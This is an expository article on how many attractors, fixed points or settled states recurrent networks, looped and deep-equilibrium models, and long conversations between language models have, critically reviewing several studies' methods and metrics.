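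Qian and Pehlevan used a different method to find alternative solutions. They trained one network normally, then trained a second with a penalty when a linear formula could predict the first network's activity from its own. The penalty ignored the part of the activity that drives the output, since the task fixes that part. They then penalised a third network for similarity to the first two.

On the three-bit task, the second network had no fixed points that stabilised any of the eight outputs. The third had a fixed point at each corner of the cube, as an ordinary network does, but all eight were unstable. Someone who counted these points without checking their stability would think the third network used the ordinary mechanism.

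Ordinary solutions are not always the most robust. The alternatives were slightly less accurate under normal conditions, but with strong noise the third network did moderately better than the ordinary ones. In a task that required remembering an angle, the second network did clearly better on the hardest trials, which had strong noise and long delays, and clearly worse on trials with short delays.

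### Rings with different counts and nearly equal errors

When small weight changes break up a ring of fixed points, as in the fruit-fly model, the number of attractors can vary with almost no effect on memory over a short delay. To put numbers on this, let the remembered angle θ drift at the rate

dθ/dt = −v sin(nθ)

This ring has n stable fixed points and n saddles, and v is the highest drift speed. Suppose that v is 0.1 degrees per second. For comparison, a third ring has no fixed points and rotates steadily at the same speed:

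| Ring | Attractors | Average error after 10 seconds | After 10 minutes | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n = 1 | 1 | 0.64° | 36° | 90° |
| n = 6 | 6 | 0.64° | 15° | 15° |
| steady rotation | 1 cycle | 1° | 60° | keeps changing, up to 180° |

The first two errors are equal after 10 seconds because the average speed around either ring is 2v/π. The state takes about 1/(nv) to approach a stable point, with v in radians, which is around 10 minutes with one stable point and 1.6 minutes with six. The number of stable points affects the error much only at delays of this length.

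Ságodi and colleagues found the same pattern in networks trained to remember a direction or track a changing one. All the successful networks had a slow ring. Most rings contained separate fixed points, in varying numbers, and a few networks had slow cycles instead. In the tracking task, networks with different numbers of fixed points could perform equally well over the 256 steps used in training. In the long run, the average error was roughly inversely proportional to the number of fixed points, as in the simple model.

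Even for a single network, the number of attractors reported can depend on the method. Earlier researchers described a network trained to remember an angle as having a ring of slow points. *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) found two exact fixed points in a model for the same task, one stable and one unstable, joined by a slow loop. A less strict search may report many slow points on this loop, but only the stable fixed point is an attractor.

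### What noise and long delays require

Demands on a memory do set a minimum number of attractors if they are strict enough. Suppose that a three-bit network must hold each of its eight memories indefinitely, even while small, bounded disturbances keep pushing its activity. For each memory, consider the set of all states the network could reach under these disturbances. The output must be correct in every state, so the sets for different memories can't overlap. The activity is bounded and can't leave its set, so each set contains at least one attractor. The network must therefore have at least eight attractors.

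This argument sets no maximum, because the network can have any number of other attractors that it never reaches during the task. It also allows the eight required attractors to be cycles or chaotic attractors instead of fixed points. If the delay is finite, the minimum no longer holds, since a transient can last until the network has to respond.

Noise puts some transient solutions at a disadvantage. In *Efficiency and Robustness Partition the Solution Space for Memory in Recurrent Networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2026) trained networks to recall one of two stimuli after a delay, with penalties on weight size and activity. When the weight penalty was relatively large, the networks stored the stimuli in separate stable fixed points. Below a critical value of that penalty, the fixed points disappeared, and the networks instead kept their activity low for most of the delay and amplified it just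 before the response.

For linear networks, they derived a limit on how well this can work. Let x(t) be the activity that a stimulus of size 1 has left at time t, and let q(t) be the sensitivity of the final output to a disturbance at that time. The dot product of x and q is 1 throughout the delay, because the activity at every moment must lead to a final output of 1. Low activity therefore requires high sensitivity. Over a delay of length τ, this gives

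E_x E_q ≥ τ²

where E_x is the total squared activity and E_q the total squared sensitivity, which determines how much noise reaches the output. Halving the activity doubles the smallest possible effect of the noise. The exact limit does not carry over to networks with tanh units, but in their simulations the networks with less activity were also more sensitive to noise.

In a related model of a mouse's motor cortex, the networks had to be trained with noise to keep a choice stable when the signal to respond came later than usual. Noise during training can thus make lasting states more likely, but Qian and Pehlevan's earlier alternatives show that networks can also tolerate noise without stable fixed points.

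Harder tasks also seem to make the dynamics of independently trained networks more alike. In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) compared 3,400 networks on four tasks. With more input channels, longer delays or an additional output, the networks' dynamics became more alike but their weights became more different. Larger networks were more alike in both dynamics and weights. The study didn't count attractors, so it doesn't show whether the counts converged. It also covers only the solutions that training finds. Huang, Ostrow and colleagues found that wider image classifiers have a larger share of flat directions, so there may be more alternatives near each solution even as training settles on fewer of them.

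### From a number to a mechanism

The number of fixed points is therefore weak evidence about how a network works. Qian and Pehlevan's third network has a fixed point at every corner, but none of these points is a stable memory. Rings with one attractor and rings with six store an angle in nearly the same way. Researchers also need to check whether each point is stable, how fast the activity moves near it, and whether the memory persists when they disturb the state or extend the delay.

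The minimum from strict memory demands is more useful because it can reveal an incomplete search. Holding three bits indefinitely requires at least eight attractors, one for each combination of bits. If a three-bit network passes every test with long delays and disturbances, but a search finds only five attractors, either the search missed at least three or some of the memories are slow transients that would fail in a longer test.

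## How many equilibria do continuous-depth and looped networks have?

Some networks run through depth instead of time. They take one input, apply the same layers to their state many times, and then produce an output. The input stays fixed, so we can count the equilibria for each input separately. Many of these networks seem to have exactly one equilibrium per input, in some cases because their design guarantees it. Others have several, and some never settle into an equilibrium.

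### Depth as time

In many deep networks, each layer adds a correction F(z) to the state z it receives. If all layers share the same weights and each adds only a small fraction of the correction, the stack approximates the differential equation dz/dt = F(z), with depth as time. A neural ordinary differential equation (neural ODE) uses this equation directly. *Train Stochastic Non Linear Coupled ODEs to Classify and Generate* (Gagliani, Pacifico et al., 2025) describes neural ODEs as the continuous-time limit of recurrent networks. The input usually sets the starting state, and the output is the state at a fixed time, such as t = 1.

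In such a short run, the state may not get close to an attractor. In the single unit with w = 2, whose attractors are at ±1.915, a state that starts at 0.1 reaches about 0.27 at t = 1. If all inputs lie between −1 and 1, no state goes beyond ±1.5 in that time. We could therefore rewrite the unit's equation beyond ±1.5 to give it any number of attractors, or none, without changing any output. The number of attractors matters only if the network runs long enough to approach them.

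*Deep Equilibrium Models* (Bai, Kolter and Koltun, 2019) removes the time limit by defining the output as a state z* that solves z* = f(z*; x), where x is the input and f is a block of layers. If repeatedly applying the block converges, z* is the limit. A root-finding algorithm that starts at zero searches for z*. Training needs only the final state, so memory use does not grow with depth.

Looped language models apply the same block of layers to a text a limited number of times, updating a separate state for each token (a word or part of a word). This loop runs before the model produces the next token, so whether the loop settles is a separate question from whether a long conversation settles.

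### What makes an equilibrium unique

Bai and colleagues observed that their models tended to converge, but did not prove that they must. The equation z = f(z; x) can have no solution, one or many. The unit z → max(0, z) + 1 has no fixed point because each update increases z. The unit z → 2 tanh(z) + x has three when x is 0. If the block is continuous and its output is bounded, as normalisation layers can ensure, it has at least one equilibrium and may have more. The root finder may also return an unstable equilibrium, such as zero for the tanh unit with x = 0.

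The simplest way to guarantee a single equilibrium is to make f a contraction. This means that one update multiplies the distance between any two states by at most some number L below 1. Banach's fixed-point theorem then says that there is exactly one fixed point and that the network reaches it from every start:

- **Existence:** Each step is at most L times as long as the one before, so the total distance travelled is finite and the state converges.
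- **Uniqueness:** Two fixed points at a distance D would still be D apart after an update, but a contraction brings them to within LD, so D must be zero.

After k updates, the distance to the fixed point is at most L^k times the initial distance. With L = 0.5, 20 updates are enough to reduce the distance by a factor of a million, and with L = 0.9, 132 are enough. The unit z → w tanh(z) + x is a contraction for every input x when w is between −1 and 1.

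Contraction rules out strong connections of every kind, but only self-reinforcing ones can create extra equilibria. Monotone-operator designs restrict only these. They solve z = σ(Wz + Ux), where σ acts on each unit separately with a slope between 0 and 1, as tanh and ReLU do. The weights must satisfy d·Wd ≤ (1 − m)|d|² for every vector d and some positive m. If two solutions differ by d, the inputs to their units differ by Wd. Because of the limits on σ's slope, each component of d has the same sign as the matching component of Wd and is no larger in size, so |d|² ≤ d·Wd. Combined with the condition on the weights, this gives |d|² ≤ (1 − m)|d|², which is possible only if d is zero, so there is at most one solution. The same condition guarantees that one exists.

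The unit z → tanh(−5z + x) meets this condition despite its large weight, because a rise in its activity pushes the activity back down. With x = 0, its only fixed point is zero, but repeating the update makes the activity jump between about 1 and −1. A unique equilibrium is therefore not always an attractor of the loop, and here the network needs a solver that takes smaller steps to reach it.

Subhomogeneous designs guarantee a unique equilibrium, and the proof compares states by their ratios. In the simplest version, all activities are positive and raising one never lowers another. Multiplying all activities by a factor s above 1 multiplies the outputs by at most s^μ, where μ is below 1. If two states differ by at most a factor s in every unit, they therefore differ by at most a factor s^μ after one update. For example, the unit z → √(10z) has μ = ½ and one positive fixed point, at 10. Starting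 from 1,000, it moves to 100, 31.6 and 17.8. This map is not a contraction in the ordinary sense, because its slope is very steep near zero.

### Where the input enters

If the input only sets the starting state, a network needs several attractors so that different inputs can lead to different ones. With only one attractor, it eventually gives the same output for every input. If the network instead receives the input again at every step, which is called input injection or recall, each input has its own equation and can have its own equilibrium.

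*Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (Labovich, 2026) proves a limit on the fixed points of smooth networks without input injection. These points solve f(z) = z, which has as many equations as unknowns. For almost all weights, the solutions are isolated, and there are finitely many if the state stays in a bounded region. The input can only select from this fixed list. Such networks are also hard to train, because the effect of a small change in the input fades exponentially as the state approaches a stable fixed point.

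Labovich trained small looped transformers on chess, Sudoku and cumulative sums of bits. On the sums, every network without injection scored 0% when trained on 32 bits and tested on 512. Labovich's explanation is that the fixed points depend on the length of the input, so what a network learns about the basins at one length is of little use at another.

Gagliani and colleagues chose a design without injection and planted one attractor per class. Their network classifies images of handwritten digits, with one unit for each of the 784 pixels. The image is the starting state, and without noise the activity follows

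dx_i/dt = −x_i + Σ_j A_ij x_j²/(c + x_j²)

with c = 1/8. They assign a block of units to each digit and fix part of the weight matrix A so that ten chosen states are fixed points. In each of these states, one digit's block is at 0.854 and the other units are at zero. Training adjusts the rest of A until images of a digit flow to that digit's state. The network classified 98.6% of test images correctly.

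Planting ten fixed points creates many others. A block whose units all have the same value behaves like a single unit, with fixed points where x = x²/(c + x²), which are 0, 0.146 and 0.854. Every combination of these values across the ten blocks is a fixed point of the whole network, so the network has at least 3^10, or 59,049, fixed points, as many as ten uncoupled bistable units have.

Gagliani and colleagues show that any of these states with a block at 0.146, where the slope is +0.71, compared with −0.71 at 0.854, is unstable. That leaves 1,024 possible attractors: the ten intended ones, the all-zero state, and 1,013 states in which two or more blocks are active. The all-zero state is always stable, because the equation squares the activities, which makes small disturbances too weak to spread. Whether the others are stable depends on the trained weights. Training also reshapes the state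 space, so there could be more fixed points.

The researchers suggest two ways to handle the extra states. Setting one unit of each block to 0.146 in the planted patterns reduces the number of combinations from 3^C to 2^C for C classes. They also used the combinations themselves as targets; four planted states have 16 combinations, enough to give each of the ten digits its own target.

The Attractor Models in *Solve the Loop* (Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad, 2026) use injection. A standard transformer proposes an output, and a second, usually smaller network refines it, reading the original proposal again at every step, until the refined output nearly stops changing. In a version with 60 million parameters, adding the proposal at every step, rather than using it only as the starting state, raised the share of tokens that converged within the allowed number of steps from 12.4% to 99.7%. It also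 made the model much better at predicting text.

After training, the proposal is often already close to the equilibrium, and the predictions are nearly as good without the refinement. The equilibrium then matters mainly as a target during training.

### Looped language models that settle, and one that drifts

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested whether four looped language models settle. The models were Ouro, Huginn, Parcae and a version of Llama that other researchers had converted into a looped model. Blayney and colleagues ran the models on 256 maths problems and measured how far each layer's state was from its state at the 128th loop. This distance fell quickly in Huginn, Parcae and the converted Llama, but Ouro kept drifting.

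Each layer in the loop settles at a different state, so a settled model goes through the same sequence of layer states on every pass. Because the state is the same after each complete pass, the loop is at an equilibrium, not in a limit cycle. The six layer states of the converted Llama are one equilibrium observed at six places in the block, and we should count them once.

In Huginn, about 0.02% of tokens kept oscillating or drifting instead of settling, and a long prompt describing the assistant's personality raised this to 0.14%. Blayney and colleagues chose the detection thresholds by eye, so the exact rates are uncertain.

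Ouro is the only one of the four models without input injection. To separate the effects of architecture and training, the researchers also tested 12-layer models with random weights. Most designs reached a stable fixed point with injection, but none did without it. Ouro's arrangement of normalisation layers was unstable even with injection, so the lack of injection may not be the only reason for its drift.

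Part of the explanation lies in how the loop carries over its old state. For models that do not normalise this state, Blayney and colleagues write the update as

z → Az + Be + R(z, e)

where e is the input and R contains everything nonlinear. Without injection, A is the identity matrix, so its spectral radius (the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues) is 1 and the linear part never forgets the old state. With injection, A is part of a learned matrix. Its spectral radius was 0.24 in Huginn and between 0.45 and 0.52 in three converted models, although the linear description does not strictly apply to Huginn, which normalises its state.

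These values describe only A, not the Jacobian of the whole loop, so they do not prove that the loop is stable or has a single equilibrium. For example, the unit z → 0.5z + 2 tanh(z) has a linear part of only 0.5 but two attractors, at about ±4.

A controlled experiment gives better evidence that A matters. Blayney and colleagues replaced A with a single number in small Parcae models, trained them with at most 16 loops, and then ran them for up to 128. The models remained stable when the number was 0.25, but when it was 1, the state kept growing and predictions worsened beyond the trained depth.

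In *Towards Looped Models Done Right*, Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured when each token converged in Huginn, counting a token as converged once its state changed by less than 2% per loop for the rest of the run. Tokens in the same text converged after different numbers of loops, and some later tokens converged before earlier ones. A token's position correlated only weakly (0.14) with how many loops it took to converge. Some of the converged states may be slow points, because a state can meet the 2% threshold while still moving slightly.

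They also prove a condition for uniqueness. A token's state depends on earlier tokens but not on later ones. If the states of the earlier tokens settle and the token's own update is a contraction, the token has one equilibrium. Applying this to each token in turn gives one equilibrium for the whole text. Without contraction, every token could have two stable states for each combination of earlier states, and a 100-token text would then have 2^100 stable equilibria. Convergence in Huginn does not show that its updates are contractions.

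How a looped model is trained affects whether its loop settles. Huang and colleagues trained models with five loops and then ran them for 64. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose by more than 25% in models trained with gradients through all five loops, but by at most 2% in those trained with gradients through only the last two.

### An equilibrium that moves at every step

In the Continuous Thought Machine image classifier, stability comes from the architecture. The network updates its state 50 times while building up a memory of its past activity. Because the update rule includes this memory, it changes at every step. *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve* freezes the memory at one step and applies the resulting map repeatedly until the state settles. The state reached a stable fixed point for 3,055 of 3,072 combinations of image and step. The Jacobian at these points had a median spectral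 radius of 0.15 and a maximum of 0.95.

A completely untrained network also had only stable fixed points, with a median spectral radius of 0.05. In a fairer comparison, which kept the trained image-processing layers but left the recurrent part untrained, the median was 0.24. Training therefore made the already stable fixed points somewhat more stable.

The trained map can stretch some disturbances about threefold before they decay, so Banach's theorem does not apply with the ordinary distance. Under another measure of distance, the map is a contraction close to each fixed point, but this proves only that no other fixed point lies nearby.

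In normal operation the memory keeps changing, so the fixed point moves before the network reaches it. The network follows one step behind, and on average its state was 5.9 units from the previous step's fixed point and 41.4 from the current one.

### What varies when there is only one equilibrium

A good classifier and an untrained network can both have exactly one equilibrium for every input, so they can't be distinguished by their counts. They differ in how the equilibrium moves when the input changes.

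The unit z → ½ tanh(z) + x shows this in one dimension. Its equilibrium is 0 when x = 0 and about 0.2 when x = 0.1. Every value of x gives a different equilibrium, so over all inputs there are infinitely many. In a larger network, a small change Δx in the input moves the equilibrium by approximately

Δz* = (I − J)⁻¹ B Δx

where J is the Jacobian of the update with respect to the state and B is its derivative with respect to the input. In the example, J is ½ at zero, so the equilibrium moves twice as far as the input. An eigenvalue of J close to 1 can make the equilibrium very sensitive to some changes in the input. The Jacobian can therefore reveal differences between networks that the count does not.

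In the Continuous Thought Machine, most of this movement is the same for every image. *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve* attributes 66% of the variance in the fixed points to a path that all images share, 10.5% to the image's class and 24% to the individual image. To understand how this network classifies images, we would need to study the fixed points' small displacements from the shared path.

### One start or every start

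Most of the evidence from looped language models concerns whether a run converges, not whether it has only one equilibrium to converge to. Blayney et al. and Huang et al. compare the states of a run with later states of the same run, and a network with many equilibria can pass this test as easily as a network with one. Huginn normally starts from a random state, so a better test of uniqueness would be to run it many times on the same text and compare the final states.

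Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad compared starting states and found that 71.3% of tokens converged from zero, 78.9% from random noise and 99.7% from the transformer's proposal. But they trained a separate model for each kind of start, so the comparison does not show whether one model reaches the same equilibrium from every start.

The 3,456 restarts of the Continuous Thought Machine are a real test of uniqueness, and none reached a second basin. But they were spread over 192 combinations of image and step, with only 18 restarts for each. For any one combination, 18 restarts have about a 15% chance of missing a basin that contains 10% of the states.

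The Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a looped network that solves Sudoku puzzles, can reach different outcomes from different starting states. It has input injection, meaning that it receives the puzzle again at every update. Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, found two competing states for the same puzzle, one with the correct solution and one with a wrong one. Runs that started closer to the correct state reached it in one or two updates, while runs that started closer to the wrong state stayed near it for many updates or never left. *Flow Reasoning Models* (2026) calls stable states with wrong solutions "spurious fixed points".

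In that example, the model first lingered at the wrong state and then moved to the correct one without any disturbance, so the wrong state may be a slow point rather than an attractor. For other puzzles, the model converged to a wrong solution and stayed there. If the correct solution is also stable for one of those puzzles, the network has at least two attractors for that input.

The correct solution is not always stable. On puzzles missing only one row or one cell, the model kept a stable answer about 75% of the time. Adding easier puzzles to the training data fixed this.

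The model always starts from the same state, so a single run can reveal at most one attractor per puzzle. Ren and Liu got round this by swapping digits, for example writing every 3 as a 7 and every 7 as a 3, which gives the model a new input without changing the puzzle's logic. Taking a majority vote over nine relabelled versions raised accuracy from 55.0% to 73.2%. A wrong answer on one version therefore often depends on the arbitrary choice of digits, and a model that fails a puzzle in a single run may still be able to solve an equivalent one.

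## Do language models in long conversations settle into a countable set of behaviours?

Long conversations between language models often end in recognisable patterns, such as farewells that never finish or a sentence that both sides keep repeating. The usual pattern differs between models, but the existing studies don't establish how many patterns any one model has. Researchers can count one pattern or many in the same conversations, depending on how long the conversations run and how the researchers group them.

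### Text that feeds back

A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next in a text. A program draws one token according to these probabilities and adds it to the text, which becomes the model's next input. When two copies of a model converse, each copy's reply becomes part of the other's input.

In this loop the state is the text, whereas in a looped model a hidden state can settle before the model produces a token. Text changes in whole tokens, so we can't change it by a tiny amount and compute a Jacobian. Each token is also drawn at random, so the same text can continue in different ways.

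A transcript grows with every message, so the complete state of a conversation can't repeat while the transcript still fits in the context window, the most text the model can read at once. Once the transcript is longer than that, the oldest text drops out as new text arrives, and the state can repeat. When researchers say that a shorter conversation has settled, they mean that some feature of its recent messages has stopped changing or keeps recurring.

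### Paraphrases that alternate

In the simplest loop, a model rewrites its own text. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had eight models paraphrase human-written sentences 15 times, each time starting from the latest paraphrase. Although a sentence can be reworded in many ways, the models tended to alternate between two groups of similar wordings. In one example, the US Senate filibuster is called a "safeguard" in round 7, a "protection" in round 8 and a "safeguard" again in round 9.

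To measure whether the paraphrases alternated between two versions, the researchers calculated the edit distance between each paraphrase and the one two rounds earlier, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. Subtracting the average distance from 1 gives a periodicity score. For English sentences, the score was 0.60 for Llama 3 70B and 0.86 for Qwen2.5 7B. A text that stopped changing would also score 1, so the score alone doesn't prove alternation. Consecutive paraphrases stayed less similar than paraphrases two rounds apart, which is better evidence of it.

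Wang and colleagues then tried to break the cycle in longer texts:

| Change | Score without it | Score with it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt demanding more varied grammar and syntax | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Replacing words with synonyms | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Inserting or deleting words at random | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Swapping words | 0.77 | 0.62 |

The last three changes affected 5% of the text in every round. These edits make any two versions less alike, which directly accounts for some of the drop in the score. The cycle also persisted when the researchers picked one of four prompts at random in each round, and when they alternated among four models. Higher temperatures, which make unlikely tokens more probable, made the paraphrases differ more but did not remove the cycle. Raising the temperature further only produced nonsense.

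The experiment's selection method favoured repetition. In each round, the researchers generated ten candidates and kept the most likely one. Picking a candidate at random or picking the least likely one weakened the cycle, but picking the least likely one lost more of the original meaning.

The period of two comes partly from the instructions. A paraphrase has to differ from its input, so the text can't stay the same, and returning to the previous version is an obvious way to reword the current one. When the researchers also showed the model the previous version, so that the new text had to differ from both, the period became three.

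The two alternating groups of wordings in these results belong to one cycle, so they count as one attractor rather than two. A sentence with a different meaning should end in a different cycle, and a thousand unrelated sentences could therefore lead to about a thousand cycles, all of the same kind.

### Why sampled states are usually temporary

A Markov chain is a random process in which the next state depends only on the current one. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) showed that a language model with a limited context window is a Markov chain whose states are all the possible texts that fit in the window. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a window of just 1,000, the chain has about 10^4,699 states.

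They prove that the chain has only one stationary distribution, which gives the share of time it spends in each state in the long run, whatever the starting text. This is because a model normally gives every token a probability above zero, so the chain can move from any full window to any other by drawing the right tokens. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) gives the corresponding result for simple models that predict each token from a fixed number of preceding ones, provided that every context can eventually lead to every other and the chain doesn't cycle with a fixed period.

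No region of text is then impossible to leave, so a conversation that seems to have settled is only in a metastable state.

This argument has exceptions. If the program always takes the most likely token, the process is deterministic and must end in an exact cycle, because the number of possible windows is finite. Different starting texts can lead to different cycles. Many programs also discard unlikely tokens before drawing one, as Wang and colleagues did, and this can make some regions impossible to leave.

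The stationary distribution may also be irrelevant to real conversations, because they may end long before reaching it. Zekri and colleagues give an upper bound on the time needed, which depends on ε, the smallest probability of moving from one full window to another in as many steps as the window has tokens. With 10^4,699 possible windows, ε is at most 10^−4,699, so the bound is far too long to guarantee that any real conversation reaches the distribution. The true time could be much shorter.

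In a toy model with two symbols and a window of three, the chain reached its stationary distribution after about 30 steps at a temperature of 2 and 300 steps at a temperature of 1. At 0.2, it had still not reached it after a million steps. The weights were the same at all three temperatures, so temperature alone can change how many states seem permanent.

A chain with two regions, A and B, shows how the count depends on time. At each step, it moves to the other region with probability 0.01 and otherwise stays:

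| | Next step in A | Next step in B |
|---|---|---|
| Now in A | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Now in B | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The average stay in a region is 1/0.01 = 100 steps. The matrix has eigenvalues 1 and 0.98. The eigenvalue of 1 belongs to the stationary distribution, which is half A and half B. The other shows how quickly the chain forgets where it started, because the difference between the probabilities of A and B shrinks by 2% per step. A chain that starts in A is there after n steps with probability

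½(1 + 0.98^n)

After 50 steps, 68% of the runs that started in region A are in A, including the 61% that never left. Someone who watched a few runs of that length would probably report two lasting states. Over 10,000 steps, a run switches about 100 times and spends roughly half its time in each region, wherever it started, so the same observer would report one long-run pattern of behaviour.

In a larger chain, several eigenvalues close to 1 indicate several metastable regions. If a clear gap separates them from the other eigenvalues, the number of regions stays the same over a range of timescales. Without a gap, the number changes gradually with the length of observation.

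Real conversations probably don't have a constant chance of leaving a state. Wang and colleagues attribute the cycles they found to self-reinforcement, in which a model becomes more and more likely to repeat forms of text it has already produced. But repetition can also end a loop. *models have some pretty funny attractor states* describes an experiment in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 exchanged several empty messages. One copy then wrote that the silence was itself a loop, and they started saying goodbye again. An observer who had stopped the conversation a few turns earlier might have recorded silence as its final state.

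### "Spiritual bliss"

The best-known example comes from the AI company Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's tests. Anthropic connected two copies of the model and gave them minimal instructions, such as telling them they had complete freedom. In 90–100% of conversations, the copies soon turned to consciousness and their own existence. They then moved on to effusive gratitude, and by turn 30 most conversations had reached themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, emoji or near-empty messages. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor state and reported that it had not trained the model to behave this way.

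The state also appeared when the model had a specific task. In automated tests of its alignment, some involving harmful tasks, about 13% of conversations reached it within 50 turns. We can't infer from this how many would have reached it eventually. If the chance of entering the state were the same at every turn, 13% after 50 turns would become about 75% after 500.

The rules of the conversation also affect where it ends up. When either copy could end the exchange, conversations stopped after about seven turns on average, typically after some philosophy and thanks but before the spiritual phase. An ended conversation never resumes, so ending is a permanent state, which the other experiments did not allow.

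Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, looked for the same state in seven other models. Each model held five conversations of 60 messages with a copy of itself, under a similar open-ended prompt. Four models (Qwen3 235B, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash) reached the state within the first half of the conversation and stayed there. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly did not.

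If a model's five conversations all stayed in the state for their last 30 messages, that gives 150 messages without an exit. Assuming the chance of leaving is constant, we can be 95% confident only that it is below 2% per message. The average stay could be as short as 50 messages, so the results don't show that the state is permanent.

The researchers' method of detecting the state also limits what they could find. A language model assigned each conversation to one of six phases taken from earlier work on spiritual bliss, and the researchers counted the last two as bliss. A conversation that settled into something else, such as designing software, would have no phase of its own. They also plotted how fast the phase changed and interpreted a rate near zero in the last phases as a stable point. But the scale ends at phase six, so a conversation that kept changing after reaching that phase would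 also seem to have stopped.

Other tests suggest that several end states are common. *models have some pretty funny attractor states* reports that GPT-5.2 drifted towards designing systems and procedures when started with five different open-ended prompts. In *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a summary of later tests by Anthropic, the most common topic across 200 conversations per model was consciousness for Claude Opus 4, "performativity" for Opus 4.6 and the conversation itself for Haiku 4.5.

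The shares in that summary are lower than the original report might suggest. Consciousness was the main topic in only about 35% of Opus 4's conversations, although the word appeared in all 200 conversations that the 2025 system card analysed. The two sets of tests used different prompts, and a conversation can easily mention a subject without making it the main topic.

### Debates between models

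Ko and Geiping (2026) compared the final states of different models numerically in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*. They ran 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics, such as school uniforms and the death penalty, with one speaker for the proposal and one against. The speakers were copies of one model in some debates and different models in others.

The researchers converted each reply into a vector of 384 numbers using a sentence encoder, a network that gives similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. They subtracted the average vector for the topic to reduce the effect of subject matter, and used each debate's last turn as its endpoint. They then asked whether debates between copies of the same model ended in their own region of the vector space.

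Let W(A) be the average squared distance of model A's endpoints from their centre, and let d²(A, B) be the average squared distance between an endpoint of A and one of B. The basin separation score is

S(A) = d²(A, B) / W(A)

where B is the model that makes d² smallest. Ko and Geiping found scores from 1.50 for Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash, and interpreted any value above 1 as separation from the nearest model. But the score can never fall below 1. If D is the distance between the two centres, expanding the squares gives

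d²(A, B) = W(A) + W(B) + D²

and therefore

S(A) = 1 + (W(B) + D²) / W(A)

Two models with identical endpoints would score 2. For example, if both have endpoints at −1 and 1 on a line, W is 1 and the four squared distances between one model's endpoints and the other's are 0, 4, 4 and 0, which average 2.

We can break down the highest score, 4.08, using the published figures. Gemini Flash's endpoints have a spread W of 0.072. The nearest model, GPT-4o mini, has a spread of 0.143, and the squared distance between their centres is about 0.078. Of the 4.08, 1 is automatic, about 2 comes from GPT-4o mini's wider spread, and only about 1.1 comes from the distance between the centres.

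Four of the eight models scored below 2, but this doesn't show whether their regions overlap with others. The nearest region belonged to Gemini Flash, whose small spread keeps the score low. Two groups can also be clearly separate along one direction in the 384-dimensional space while variation in the other directions dominates the score.

Other results are better evidence that different models occupy different regions. Debates began in a shared region and moved apart in directions that depended on the model, and repeated runs of selected models ended in similar places. When the researchers grouped endpoints by model, the silhouette score was 0.066. This score runs from −1 to 1 and is high when points lie closer to their own group than to any other. Random labels would rarely produce a value as high as 0.066, but it indicates that the groups overlap heavily.

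### How models pull on each other

When two different models debated, their endpoints were on average 23.6% closer together than when each model debated itself. Ko and Geiping measured how far each model moved along the line from its own usual endpoint towards its partner's, as a fraction of the distance between them. GPT-4.1 nano moved 0.67 of the way on average, and Claude Haiku only 0.27. Haiku's partners also commented more on the conversation itself, as Haiku often does.

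The models typically moved sideways off that line by about 0.8 of its length, rather than simply meeting somewhere on it. Most of this movement was just the normal variation between topics.

The results also depend on the order of the calculations. If we average the endpoints over all topics before comparing models, the gap between partners shrinks by 44% instead of 23.6%. In 7 of the 17 pairings, this also changes which model seems to influence its partner more.

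When two different models talk to each other, each reply depends on both models, so the conversation may settle into patterns that neither model reaches when talking to itself. We therefore can't work out how many patterns a group of models can produce by counting each model's patterns separately.

### Counting the states of one model

Ko and Geiping drew one endpoint region per model because they grouped the endpoints by model. Their finding is about differences between models and can't show how many end states a model has. Suppose half of one model's debates end at −1 on some scale and half at +1, while all of another model's debates end at 3. The first model has a separation score of 10, even though it has two distinct end states.

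The endpoints within a model varied considerably. Between the first turn and the last, the spread across topics shrank for Gemini Flash, GPT-4o mini and Qwen 3.5 but grew for the other five models, so the debates of those five were not converging on a single endpoint. Each topic could have its own end state, or the debates could still have been changing when they stopped.

The choice of measure affects whether a conversation appears to have settled. As the debates went on, their vocabulary narrowed and most models reused more of their earlier wording, which suggests settling, but the debates also kept moving further from the original topic, which suggests the opposite. Similarly, if a model alternates between two paraphrases, a comparison of the exact words shows two alternating states, while an encoder that responded only to meaning would show a fixed point.

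Subtracting the topic averages also affects the count, because it makes endpoints less likely to group by topic. We therefore can't use this method to determine whether a model has a separate end state for each topic. With seven models and 20 topics, we could count seven regions if we group by model, 20 if we group by topic, or up to 140 distinct endings if we don't group them at all.

The studies tested some of these choices, but not all:

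| Study | How it identified states | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | edit distance | prompts, models, temperature, edits to the text |
| Ko and Geiping | sentence vectors, grouped by model | neutral roles, three runs for selected models, a second encoder |
| Anthropic | themes and word counts | varied open-ended prompts, assigned tasks, an option to leave |
| Lopez-Sola and colleagues | six preset phases | five runs per model, another identity prompt for some models, a check for ordinary farewells |
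| *models have some pretty funny attractor states* | reading the transcripts | five opening prompts, forbidden behaviours, a set topic |

The experiments with forbidden behaviours show how much prompts can matter. When the researchers told GPT-5.2 not to design systems or frameworks, the conversation began normally, but by turn 22 it contained a branching decision procedure. When they also told it to talk about climbing, it stayed on that topic, though in unusually technical detail. We could call this technical talk about climbing the same state in a new form or a second state.

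In the same experiments, Olmo, an open model whose developers publish versions from different stages of training, did not settle into a single end state. With one version, one conversation turned into a breathing exercise while another was still discussing quantum physics. With a version from earlier in training, all five conversations ended in the same kind of behaviour, an exact two-step loop, though the loop may have been different in each.

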